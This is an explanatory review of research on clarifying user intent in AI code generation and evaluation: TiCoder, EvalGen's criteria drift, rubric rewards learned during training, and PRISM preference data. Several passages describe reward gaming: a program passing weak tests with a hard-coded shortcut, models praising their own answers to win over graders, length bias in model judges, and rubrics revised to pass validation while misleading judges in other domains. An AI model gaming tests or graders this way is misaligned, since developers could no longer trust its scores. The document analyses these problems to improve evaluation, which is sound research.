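Lahiri, Naik and colleagues (2022) introduced TiCoder in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*. The programmer describes a function in words and gives its name and inputs. In the experiments, a language model wrote 100 candidate programs and 50 tests, each test pairing an input with a guess at the correct output. Many guesses are wrong, but the programmer can reject those tests.

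TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs into those that pass and those that fail:

Score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

An even split scores 1, and a test that every program passes scores 0. TiCoder shows the programmer the highest-scoring test and asks whether it matches what they want. If they answer yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test, and if they answer no, it discards the programs that pass. They can also answer "undefined" if the function isn't meant to handle the input, such as a request for the square root of −4, and then TiCoder discards nothing. It asks up to a set number of questions, then ranks the surviving programs by how many of the remaining tests they pass. The programmer hasn't confirmed those tests, so the final ranking still relies on the model's guesses.

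The score uses the same idea as the robot's information gain, but it treats all programs as equally likely and assumes the programmer never makes mistakes. It also ignores programs that crash. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with an empty list as input. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the test scored 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of any test. But the correct program also crashed on the empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and asking the question didn't help.

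### Finding the shared elements of two lists

Lahiri illustrates the loop with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. Suppose the language model writes four programs:

| Program | What it returns | Result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | Result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each shared value once | [2, 3] | [2] |
| B | Every item in the first list that is also in the second | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
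| C | As many copies of each value as both lists contain | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| D | Items that match at the same position | [ ] | [2] |

The model also proposes two tests. The first gives [2, 3] as the correct result for the first pair of lists, and the second gives [2, 2] for the second pair. Three programs pass the first test and one fails, for a score of 1/3. Two pass the second test and two fail, for a score of 1, so TiCoder asks about that test first.

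The programmer answers no, which eliminates B and C. The first test now separates A from D, and a yes eliminates D, leaving only A. By rejecting the other test, the programmer has also established that the result shouldn't contain both copies of the 2.

If the programmer had accepted [2, 2], B and C would both have remained, and the first test couldn't have distinguished them. TiCoder would have needed another input, such as the pair [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3], for which B returns [2, 2, 3] and C returns [2, 3].

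Lahiri concludes from the rejection that the programmer wants a set, a collection in which no value repeats. That is the most likely explanation, but the rejection shows only that [2, 2] is wrong. Someone who wanted only the values that occur exactly once in each list would also reject [2, 2], because they would expect an empty result. They would also accept the first test, so they would end up with A, which agrees with both answers, even though none of the four programs does what they want. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested a version of TiCoder in which people supply the correct output. In that version, the programmer would have typed [2] or [ ], which would have shown which of the two results they wanted.

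### Accuracy with a user who is never wrong

To test TiCoder on hundreds of problems, the researchers simulated the user. They used MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems with a correct program for each. The simulated user runs the correct program on the test's input. It answers yes if the output matches the test's expected output, no if it differs, and "undefined" if the program crashes. First-attempt accuracy is the share of problems for which the first program offered passes a set of hidden tests.

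In August 2022, Lahiri and colleagues reported that one question raised the accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, from 48.39% to 70.49% on MBPP. Up to five questions raised it to 85.48%. In an October 2023 revision, they reported gains from one question of 22.49 percentage points on MBPP and 24.79 on HumanEval.

The comparison overstates TiCoder's gain because the 48.39% comes from sampling varied programs and picking one at random. When Codex instead always chose its most probable next token, it reached 61.36% on MBPP without asking anything. One question improved on that by about 9 points. The choice of question also mattered, since asking about a randomly chosen test gave only 62.06%.

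Fakhoury and colleagues extended the experiment to seven models in 2024. One version of their abstract gives an average gain of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, and another gives 38.43. Their detailed results support neither figure. Across all seven models and both collections, the average gain is about 33.5 points when the simulated user corrects wrong outputs and about 26 when it only accepts or rejects them.

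Stronger models gained less. With up to five accept-or-reject questions, the small model CodeGen2.5-7B rose from 28.32% to 69.58% on MBPP, while GPT-4-turbo rose from 69.80% to 83.12%, with 80.71% reached after the first question. Newer models would probably start higher still, but being better at programming doesn't tell a model which of two reasonable readings someone meant. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point mathematically, showing that when a model revises its code after seeing the results of running it, the ambiguity of the request limits how much the feedback can help.

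The simulated user also knows more than a real user would. It can confirm the 335th Fibonacci number, and it has an answer for every unusual case, including those a programmer has never considered. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what TiCoder could achieve with real users on these problems.

### Results with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a study with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each person did three tasks, each with a different assistant. One assistant showed five programs. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. One of these asked people to accept or reject each test, and the other asked them to supply the output. Participants then had to find the correct program or say that none was correct.

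| | No tests | Accept or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% (not significant) |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 (not significant) | 254 (not significant) |

Accepting or rejecting tests roughly doubled the share of correct evaluations (p = 0.001). This may be because the tests shortened the list to three or four programs if people answered correctly, and also gave them concrete cases to reason about. One participant without tests struggled with the phrase "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they came up with their own example.

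However, the study provides little evidence about discovering what someone wants. The researchers chose the tasks, explained them when asked, and picked tests that would catch at least one faulty program. They also clarified one request. The original MBPP wording, "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", leaves open whether aa_bb_cc should count, but the study's version specifies two sequences and a single underscore. Participants therefore used the tests to check code against a fairly precise description, which is useful but easier than settling an ambiguity in their own request.

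### When people approve the wrong answer

In one task, the code had to return the smallest number, counting up from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the correct output is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

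A mistake like this is serious because TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with an answer, including all the correct ones. The robot's algorithm treats each answer as evidence that could be wrong, so later answers can outweigh a mistake. TiCoder could similarly move conflicting programs down the list instead of deleting them.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that people approve things they shouldn't. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are checks that a program's output should always satisfy. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

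One function in the study returned the shared elements of two lists without repeats. Its incorrect assertion looked plausible but kept duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion requires [1, 1]. A programmer could easily miss this error in a line of code but would probably notice it on seeing the two results side by side.

Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and they made people more confident than no explanation. These results don't transfer directly to TiCoder, because an assertion covers every possible input and is harder to judge than a single example. Participants were also checking assertions against a given function, not their own wishes. But the results suggest that a programmer's confident approval is weak evidence that a machine-written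 check is right.

Another option is to ask about a whole class of inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Socrates that finds situations in which candidate programs behave differently and turns the possible behaviours into a multiple-choice question. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, it might ask what should happen when a value occurs several times in both lists. In a study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of questions that asked them to give the output for a specific input. Giving the output could mean typing a whole table or finding every relevant object in a photograph. The study didn't compare multiple choice with TiCoder's yes-or-no questions.

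Asking people more questions can catch more errors but also interrupts them more often. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a 2025 survey, suggests measuring this trade-off by comparing asking people a few targeted questions with asking them to approve every test.

### Coding agents and intent formalization

When Codex appeared in 2021, programmers typically reviewed short suggestions before accepting them. Coding agents now write, test and debug entire features, and some users never read the code. Lahiri argues that people therefore need another way to check whether software does what they meant. He proposes intent formalization, which automatically translates an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. Tests are the simplest kind, assertions cover more inputs, and mathematical specifications can support a proof that a program behaves correctly on all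 inputs.

An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misread the request, its tests may repeat the mistake. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes interactive methods, in which a user clarifies the intended behaviour, from automated ones that divide requirements, tests and code among several agents. With automated methods, a program can pass every test even if no one has confirmed that the tests are right. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, so the system should ask the user about the few points where a misunderstanding is most likely.

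Finding those points is harder in a large project. TiCoder looks for disagreements among many versions of one short function, but writing many versions of a whole application would be expensive. As direct evidence that TiCoder helps people, Lahiri still cites the study of 15 programmers. He describes them as professional developers, although most were academics.

More general specifications can also miss things that a simple example would catch. Lahiri describes a machine-written specification for the shared-elements problem. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The test with [2, 3] as its expected result would have ruled that program out.

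### What an approved test gives a reward

An approved test can check a new program directly, though this requires running it. A reward model trained on preference labels instead has to predict how much someone would like the program, based on which of two other programs people preferred. A developer could set a program's reward to 1 if it passes every approved test and 0 otherwise, or to the share of tests it passes. TiCoder only uses people's answers to choose among existing programs, much like best-of-N sampling, but the approved tests could also provide a reward for training a model or check whether a later change breaks the program.

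Running the tests may also work better than showing them to a model. When Fakhoury and colleagues put all the benchmark's tests for a problem into the prompt, GPT-4-32k solved 80.88% of MBPP problems and 70.39% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. TiCoder reached 81.56% and 76.10% with one accept-or-reject question. But TiCoder had 100 candidates to choose from, and the prompted model did better than TiCoder's first choice when given five attempts.

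In its accept-or-reject version, TiCoder returns only the tests that the programmer approved. In the shared-elements example, this is the test with [2, 3] as its result. Program B also passes that test, so the decision about duplicates would be lost. A system that reuses the tests as a reward should therefore also record that [2, 2] is forbidden, or ask the programmer to approve [2].

A bad program can pass correct tests, because tests cover only the inputs they contain. Lahiri and colleagues give the example of a function that should double a number. If the only test checks that 2 becomes 4, a program that returns 4 for every input passes. This may rarely matter when a developer chooses among programs written in good faith. But rewarding a model for passing such tests would reinforce the shortcut whenever the model produced it. Extra tests hidden from the model would help catch it, as would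 assertions that apply to all inputs.

The same problem affected the methods that Barnaby and colleagues compared with Socrates. These methods checked candidate programs on a fixed set of inputs, and even with a simulated user who answered correctly, they failed to find the intended program in about 15% to 24% of tasks. Most failures involved programs that matched the intended one on every input in the set but behaved differently on others. Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks, although Barnaby and colleagues had made sure that the intended program was always among the initial candidates.

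### When several outputs would be fine

A test with one expected output works only if all other outputs would be wrong. Suppose a programmer wants the shared elements but doesn't care about their order. If they approve [2, 3], the test will reject a program that returns [3, 2]. They can't answer "undefined" to say that either order is fine, because that answer means the input itself makes no sense. A reward based on the test would therefore penalise correct programs that return the elements in a different order.

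A programmer can fix this by writing a test that ignores order. Writing such a test is much harder for a kind email or a funny poem, because there are too many acceptable outputs to list. Developers can instead check these outputs against separate criteria, but people may revise those criteria as they read more outputs.

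## Grading criteria that change as people read outputs: EvalGen

A developer who uses a language model to write product descriptions for an online shop might require each one to stay under a word limit and leave out complaints from customer reviews. A computer can check thousands of descriptions against these rules. A few lines of code can count the words, and for vaguer rules, such as the one about complaints, developers ask a second language model to read the description and answer true or false.

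These checks can be wrong too, particularly when a language model writes them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that compares such checks with a person's grades. The researchers watched people use it and found that grading changed what people were looking for.

### From criteria to automatic checks

GPT-4 reads the prompt behind the developer's software and proposes criteria in plain English. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria and decides whether code or a language model should check each one. They can also grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.

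GPT-4 then writes several versions of each check, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with these grades, and a report card shows how well the chosen checks agree with the developer. EvalGen therefore uses a person's verdicts to select checks rather than programs, as TiCoder does.

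EvalGen also picks the outputs to grade. It estimates how likely each output is to be bad from the checks that output fails, giving more weight to checks that most other outputs pass. It then alternates between showing the developer outputs that look bad and outputs that look fine.

### Coverage and false failures

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one check. A set of checks that rejects everything has a perfect coverage of 1, but its false failure rate is also 1, so it is useless. Shankar and colleagues therefore combine the two numbers in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of its two inputs:

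Alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

The researchers tested EvalGen on descriptions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the descriptions and found 49 of them bad. EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions (a coverage of 0.73) and wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones (a false failure rate of 0.39). The harmonic mean of the coverage and the share of good descriptions accepted (0.61) is about 0.66.

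The researchers compared this with SPADE, an earlier system that writes the criteria and selects the checks without letting people choose the criteria. They also tested both systems on a medical task, in which a model had to extract symptoms and other details from 84 doctor-patient conversations and leave out personal information.

| | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
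|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False failure rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 66.46% | 54.35% | 48.29% | 48.29% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught more bad outputs than SPADE with fewer than half as many checks. One of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen had a language model judge whether the whole description was positive. On the medical task, the two systems tied, and both missed two thirds of the bad outputs. Flipping a coin for each output would give a coverage and a false failure rate of about 0.5 and an alignment of 50%, slightly higher than either system's. But it would also reject half of the good outputs, while the systems rejected a tenth, so alignment is hard to interpret without coverage and the false failure rate.

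EvalGen's result is more impressive because EvalGen received only 16 grades per task, while SPADE received the grades for every output. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them had graded the outputs, so they probably knew more about the common faults than an ordinary developer would at the start. The systems also select their checks differently, so the gain on product descriptions may not come entirely from having people choose the criteria.

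A single grade for a whole output is also a poor way to test a check on one criterion. Suppose ten descriptions are bad, eight because they repeat complaints and two because they are too long. A perfect length check catches only the two long ones, so its coverage is 0.2. Four of the people who later tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately.

### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

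Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine people who had built software with language models, including engineers, startup executives and consultants. The task was to evaluate a prompt that asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of checks while thinking aloud. They could change the prompt or the task, and three did.

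Six of the nine participants asked for suggested criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two began by grading outputs. Participants typically deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. Eight were pleased with how well the suggestions matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured "writer's block". Both participants who started by grading found it useful, and one who started with criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

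Participants were less sure about the result. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the checks agreed with their grades, four answered above the midpoint, four below it and one on it. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria. Many participants sounded unsure, saying "I guess" or "sure" as they clicked.

### How the criteria changed

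The EvalGen paper describes a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. It calls the resulting changes in people's criteria "criteria drift."

Five participants wanted to add a new criterion after they came across a kind of bad output they hadn't anticipated. One of them, who had started by grading outputs, found rules that weren't in the prompt and said they couldn't have worked them out from the prompt alone. Adding a criterion was awkward in EvalGen because people had to finish the whole process and start again.

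In other cases, participants kept the wording of a criterion but changed how they interpreted it. Two participants required extracted items to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with a single exception. After seeing how often the model included exceptions, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained hashtags such as #justdoit, while others dropped the symbol and listed "Nike". They wondered whether the rule against hashtags forbade only the symbol or the brand name as well. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," they said.

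Several participants also went back to change earlier grades and were glad that the tool let them. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with their earlier grades, although they didn't think it was bad. A reward model trained on those two grades would learn a standard that the person no longer held.

These changes call for different responses. The question about Nike exposed an ambiguity in the rule, much as accepting an address ending in .edu exposed a gap in a GATE participant's rule. In such cases the later judgement is probably the better guide. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is more doubtful, because the two participants may have realised that occasional exceptions do no harm, or they may have grown used to the model's mistakes and lowered their standards. If a developer always adopts the latest criteria, a mistake can come to count as acceptable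 just because the model makes it often.

In another case, two participants had the same rule against hashtags, and both received a check that looked for the # symbol. The check matched the grades of the participant who wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The other didn't want Nike extracted at all. More grading couldn't help, because every version of the check that GPT-4 wrote misread the rule in the same way, and GPT-4 would have needed to ask what the rule meant.

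### What nine people can establish

The study shows that criteria can change within 40 minutes, even when experienced people evaluate a fairly simple task. This refutes the assumption that a developer can always collect the criteria first and the grades afterwards. The study provides little evidence of how common the changes are. Even with a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with anything from about 21% to 86% of practitioners, and these nine had answered a post about exactly this problem.

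The study also had no comparison group that thought about the criteria for as long without seeing outputs. Some participants might have found the same ambiguities just by rereading their rules. Participants didn't return a week later, so the researchers couldn't check whether the new criteria lasted.

Shankar and colleagues go further and argue that grading criteria may never stop changing. They compare graders to judges in court, who refine their standards with each new case, and to teachers, who update a marking scheme when they discover a common error and then regrade earlier work. The comparison with teachers could support the opposite conclusion, because a teacher who has marked a hundred essays on one question seldom needs to change the scheme for the next one. The argument is more convincing when the outputs keep changing, as happens when a developer edits the prompt or switches models.

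### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024; final version 2026) deliberately separated the two stages in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease. They spent about ten minutes per request writing criteria, then read three answers from different language models and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding criteria. Five language models went through the same two stages.

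The criteria again changed once people saw outputs, but the experts could specify a great deal beforehand. Dietitians set exact limits for added sugar and minimum amounts of protein and fibre before reading any answers. After reading the answers, experts tended to add criteria in response to errors and the other participants in response to gaps, while the language models did neither.

Szymanski and colleagues also found that all three groups' criteria became more alike in the second stage, because everyone wrote about features present in the answers. They warn that criteria from language models in particular may be fitted to flawed answers. Part of the change comes from the instructions, which asked participants to refine or add criteria after reading. As in the EvalGen study, no group had the extra time without also seeing the outputs.

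*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes an apparent exception. Experts helped a team write criteria for a chatbot, and the team made no major structural changes to the criteria after the experts later used the chatbot themselves. But the experts had already reviewed the chatbot's outputs alongside a model's ratings. That earlier review may have stabilized their criteria, which would fit the idea that criteria settle once people have seen enough typical outputs.

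A revised grade can also be simple inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without telling them it would come up again. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, but individual ratings moved much more. Their test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. A person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change of opinion.

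Yet the importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same. People can give different grades while their priorities remain stable, so a changed grade alone is weak evidence of criteria drift. The study couldn't detect the kinds of drift seen with EvalGen, though, because the researchers supplied all eight qualities and participants couldn't add their own.

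Zhang and colleagues also tuned a language model to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The selected ideas seemed better than the first batch, but the advantage disappeared after the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. They conclude that tuning to human judgements from a single point in time brings only temporary gains. That conclusion may be too strong, because the correction relies on a change in ratings that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

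These studies support letting people revise their criteria after reading some outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that many tools still require users to state their criteria up front. Its tool, Attune, starts from scored examples and looks for criteria that examples with the same score share and that distinguish them from examples with a different score.

### When the criteria become a reward

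As with incomplete tests, a gap in a rubric matters more once developers use it to train a model. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the following reward:

Reward = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets ÷ total of all positive weights

A language model grades the answers, and criteria for faults have negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for a correct explanation, 3 points for an example and −4 points for flattery. An answer with all three features gets (9 + 3 − 4) ÷ 12, or about 0.67.

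The researchers' example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary detail about the solubility of calcium carbonate. Both get a reward of 9 ÷ 9, or 1. As in the training of the image assistant, with equal rewards, the training method does not favour either answer.

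Some faults appear only during training. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the grader often accepted the praise. People who write a rubric in advance would be unlikely to think to forbid this.

### Adding criteria while the model trains

Online Rubrics Elicitation looks for missing criteria throughout training. For each request, the model being trained writes eight answers, and an earlier version writes eight more. A second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns the useful ones into new criteria with weights, and a further step removes duplicates. This usually leaves about eight new criteria, which join the original rubric before the grader scores the answers.

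People wrote the original rubrics, which average about 10 criteria for general requests and 18 for scientific ones. The model o3-mini does all the comparing, and nobody approves the criteria it adds. As with EvalGen's users, reading outputs leads to new criteria, but here they are a model's guesses about what people would want.

In the limewater example, o3-mini might add a criterion worth 3 points for stating that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The first answer would then get 12 ÷ 12, or 1, and the second 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. That statement is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues present it as a desirable quality that the original rubric overlooks. Training would reward the model for repeating the error, which a chemist reviewing the new criterion would probably catch.

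The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without the added criteria. In the version below, the comparison answers came from the model as it was just before each update:

| Measure | Human-written rubrics only | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4% | 56.5% |
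| New general requests, score on human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| New scientific requests, score on human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 36.2% | 38.1% |

The gain of "up to 8" points that the researchers advertise is on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. Much of the gain seems to come from longer answers, which such judges tend to favour, and it shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length. Training on the human-written rubrics alone brought no gain by this measure over the untrained model's 28.2%.

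The scores on human-written rubrics are better evidence that the added criteria help with something people asked for, because these rubrics contained none of o3-mini's additions and came with requests the model hadn't seen in training. The gains were a little over two points. Comparing two answers also worked better than having o3-mini look at one at a time, which reached a 48.1% win rate on AlpacaEval.

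Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the method. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks, and prove that the error in each training step can't exceed an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The proof doesn't cover criteria that were never part of the true reward, such as the one about carbon dioxide, and adding one of those can increase the error.

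### When models revise the rubric

Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model change together, feedback loops can form and the criteria can drift from their purpose. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which language models repeatedly revised rubrics for judging reports. The original rubrics passed 97.2% of the correct reports. After Anthropic's Opus model revised them freely, they passed only 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Opus had mostly added requirements that the reports explain how to fix the problems they described. The stricter rubrics caught many more reports with unexpected omissions, but they were useless as a reward because they failed nearly every correct report.

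The models in that experiment revised whole rubrics, while o3-mini is allowed to add only criteria that distinguish two actual answers. This restriction probably helps, but a difference between two answers may still not matter to anyone.

Agreement among several models doesn't ensure that they agree with people either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model clarified the wording of rubrics without seeing any human grades. Model judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. If two people mean different things by "no hashtags", a model can make the rule clear by choosing one of the meanings, and all the judges will apply that meaning to both people's outputs.

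Even when a person corrects a criterion, the grader may not act on the correction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on medical conversations by reversing the meaning of each criterion and leaving the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so only 16.8% of the time with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only in part or informally, so some may have been faulty. The rates are still low enough to justify testing whether editing a rubric changes the scores.

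### Agreement that doesn't carry over

EvalGen's report card compares the checks with a person's grades on a small sample. Developers often validate a rubric in a similar way before using it to label training data. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a revised rubric can match human judgements as well as the original on the examples used to check it, and still lead a model judge to noticeably worse judgements in another domain.

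The two readings of the hashtag rule show how this can happen without anyone intending it. On tweets that contain no hashtags, a check that forbids the # symbol and a check that forbids the brand behind it give identical results. A person could grade 16 such tweets, see perfect agreement and approve either check. Grading more of them wouldn't reveal the difference, which would appear only when the software processed tweets with hashtags, perhaps from a marketing campaign.

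A developer can reduce the risk by asking people to grade some outputs from every kind of task the rubric will be used for, and by choosing examples on which the old and new versions disagree. TiCoder chooses its test cases on the same principle. When the rubric provides the reward, the developer also needs fresh grades as training proceeds, because the model will start producing answers unlike any that people have graded.

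## What people say matters and what they rate highly: the PRISM data

EvalGen's nine users discovered some of their criteria only by reading outputs. With PRISM, a public data set, researchers can check in a much larger group whether what people first say they want matches what they later rate highly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the data in late 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

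Participants first filled in a survey, using sliders without numbers to mark how far they agreed that it is important for an AI to produce, for example, "factual and informative responses". They then held about six conversations on topics they chose, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they rated highest. Afterwards, participants rated that model's first answer on the attributes from the survey, rated how much each attribute mattered to their choice, and wrote feedback in their own words.

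Kirk and colleagues noticed that the survey answers correlated only weakly with the attribute ratings people gave after their conversations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for the reason in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analysed 29,347 first answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants. Their analysis covered seven attributes: helpfulness, factuality, good writing, safety, a range of viewpoints, creativity and fit with the participant's own values.

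Most people said that most of the seven attributes mattered. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average importance was 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, but only 54 for fit with their values. Chen and colleagues measured each person's priorities by comparing their importance rating for each attribute with that person's average. Thirty-three people gave all seven attributes the same rating, so they had no priorities by this measure.

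### Estimating a weight from ratings

The weight a person gives a feature is the number of points they add to an answer when the feature increases by a set amount. Suppose Ben and Carla rate the same three answers:

| Length of the answer | Ben's rating | Carla's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 50 | 85 |
| 40 words | 60 | 80 |
| 80 words | 70 | 75 |

Ben adds 10 points each time the length doubles, so his weight on length is +10 per doubling. Carla takes off 5 points, so hers is −5. Carla also gives higher scores overall, but this doesn't affect her weight, because the calculation compares each answer only with the others in the same conversation.

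Real answers differ in more than length. The 80-word answer might also be the only correct one, or come from a better model. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the weights on twelve features together:

Rating = baseline for the conversation + w1 × feature 1 + … + w12 × feature 12 + effect of the model + effect of the position on the screen + error

Three or four answers in each of six conversations are too few to determine twelve weights for one person. For most of their analysis, the researchers instead used everyone's ratings to estimate how a weight changes with something the person has said:

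A person's weight on a feature = average weight + γ × what the person said

If γ is zero, the person's statement doesn't help to predict their weight.

Most participants seem to have been more like Ben than Carla. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same message, received 5.56 more points on average. This was the strongest of the twelve associations. Relevance to the message came next, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and phrases such as "As an AI" or "I cannot" with 2.14 fewer. The survey contained no questions about length, lists or refusals.

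The preference for length may not extend to long answers, because the PRISM researchers told the models to stay within 50 words. Longer answers may also have contained more useful information. The weight was also 1.68 points higher for controversial topics than for unguided conversations.

### Measured features and perceived attributes

For each attribute in the survey, Chen and colleagues designed a measure that a program could compute from the text. The factuality measure counted numbers and capitalised words, the safety measure counted phrases such as "seek professional help", and the creativity measure tracked how varied the vocabulary was. These measures are crude. For example, a wrong date adds as much to the factuality count as a right one.

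People's priorities barely predicted their weights on these features. Averaged across the seven attributes, γ was 0.09 (standard error 0.08). The clearest sign of a link was that people who considered helpfulness more important gave somewhat more weight to relevance.

This could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that the program measured the wrong things. The participants' ratings of their chosen answers support the second explanation. Numbers and capitalised words had almost no association with how factual people found an answer (0.01 in standardised units). Length had a stronger but still weak association (0.09). People also found answers with lists more helpful and answers with refusals less helpful.

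Chen and colleagues therefore added a measure based on perception. PRISM has attribute ratings only for each person's favourite answer, so the researchers averaged other participants' ratings to estimate how factual, safe or creative people generally found each model. Participants didn't see these averages. Someone who puts factuality first should favour models with high factuality averages more than other people do.

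When all the measures were analyzed together, the average γ was 0.00 for the text features and 0.85 for the reputations. This means that when a person's priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, their weight on the model's reputation for it was 0.85 points higher, a small effect on a 100-point scale. A third measure, which combined all twelve text features to predict perceptions, fell in between at 0.33, but it wasn't reliably different from either of the others.

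Models with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for all of them, so the result might show only that some people favour good models. To test this, the researchers matched each priority with the reputation for a different attribute. The average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so people's priorities did correspond to specific attributes.

The comparison still isn't entirely fair to the text features. A reputation averages many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise, while a text feature describes a single answer. The reputations also come only from answers that somebody had already preferred.

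### Requests for shorter or longer answers

After each conversation, participants described what an ideal one would have been like. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for requests about length, such as complaints that an answer was too long or wishes for more detail. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

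These requests predicted the weight on length. For each rated conversation, the researchers took the share of the person's other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. An increase of 1 in this score lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would have a weight of roughly 2.5, about 3 points below the 5.6 of someone who never mentioned length. They would still tend to rate the longer of two answers slightly higher.

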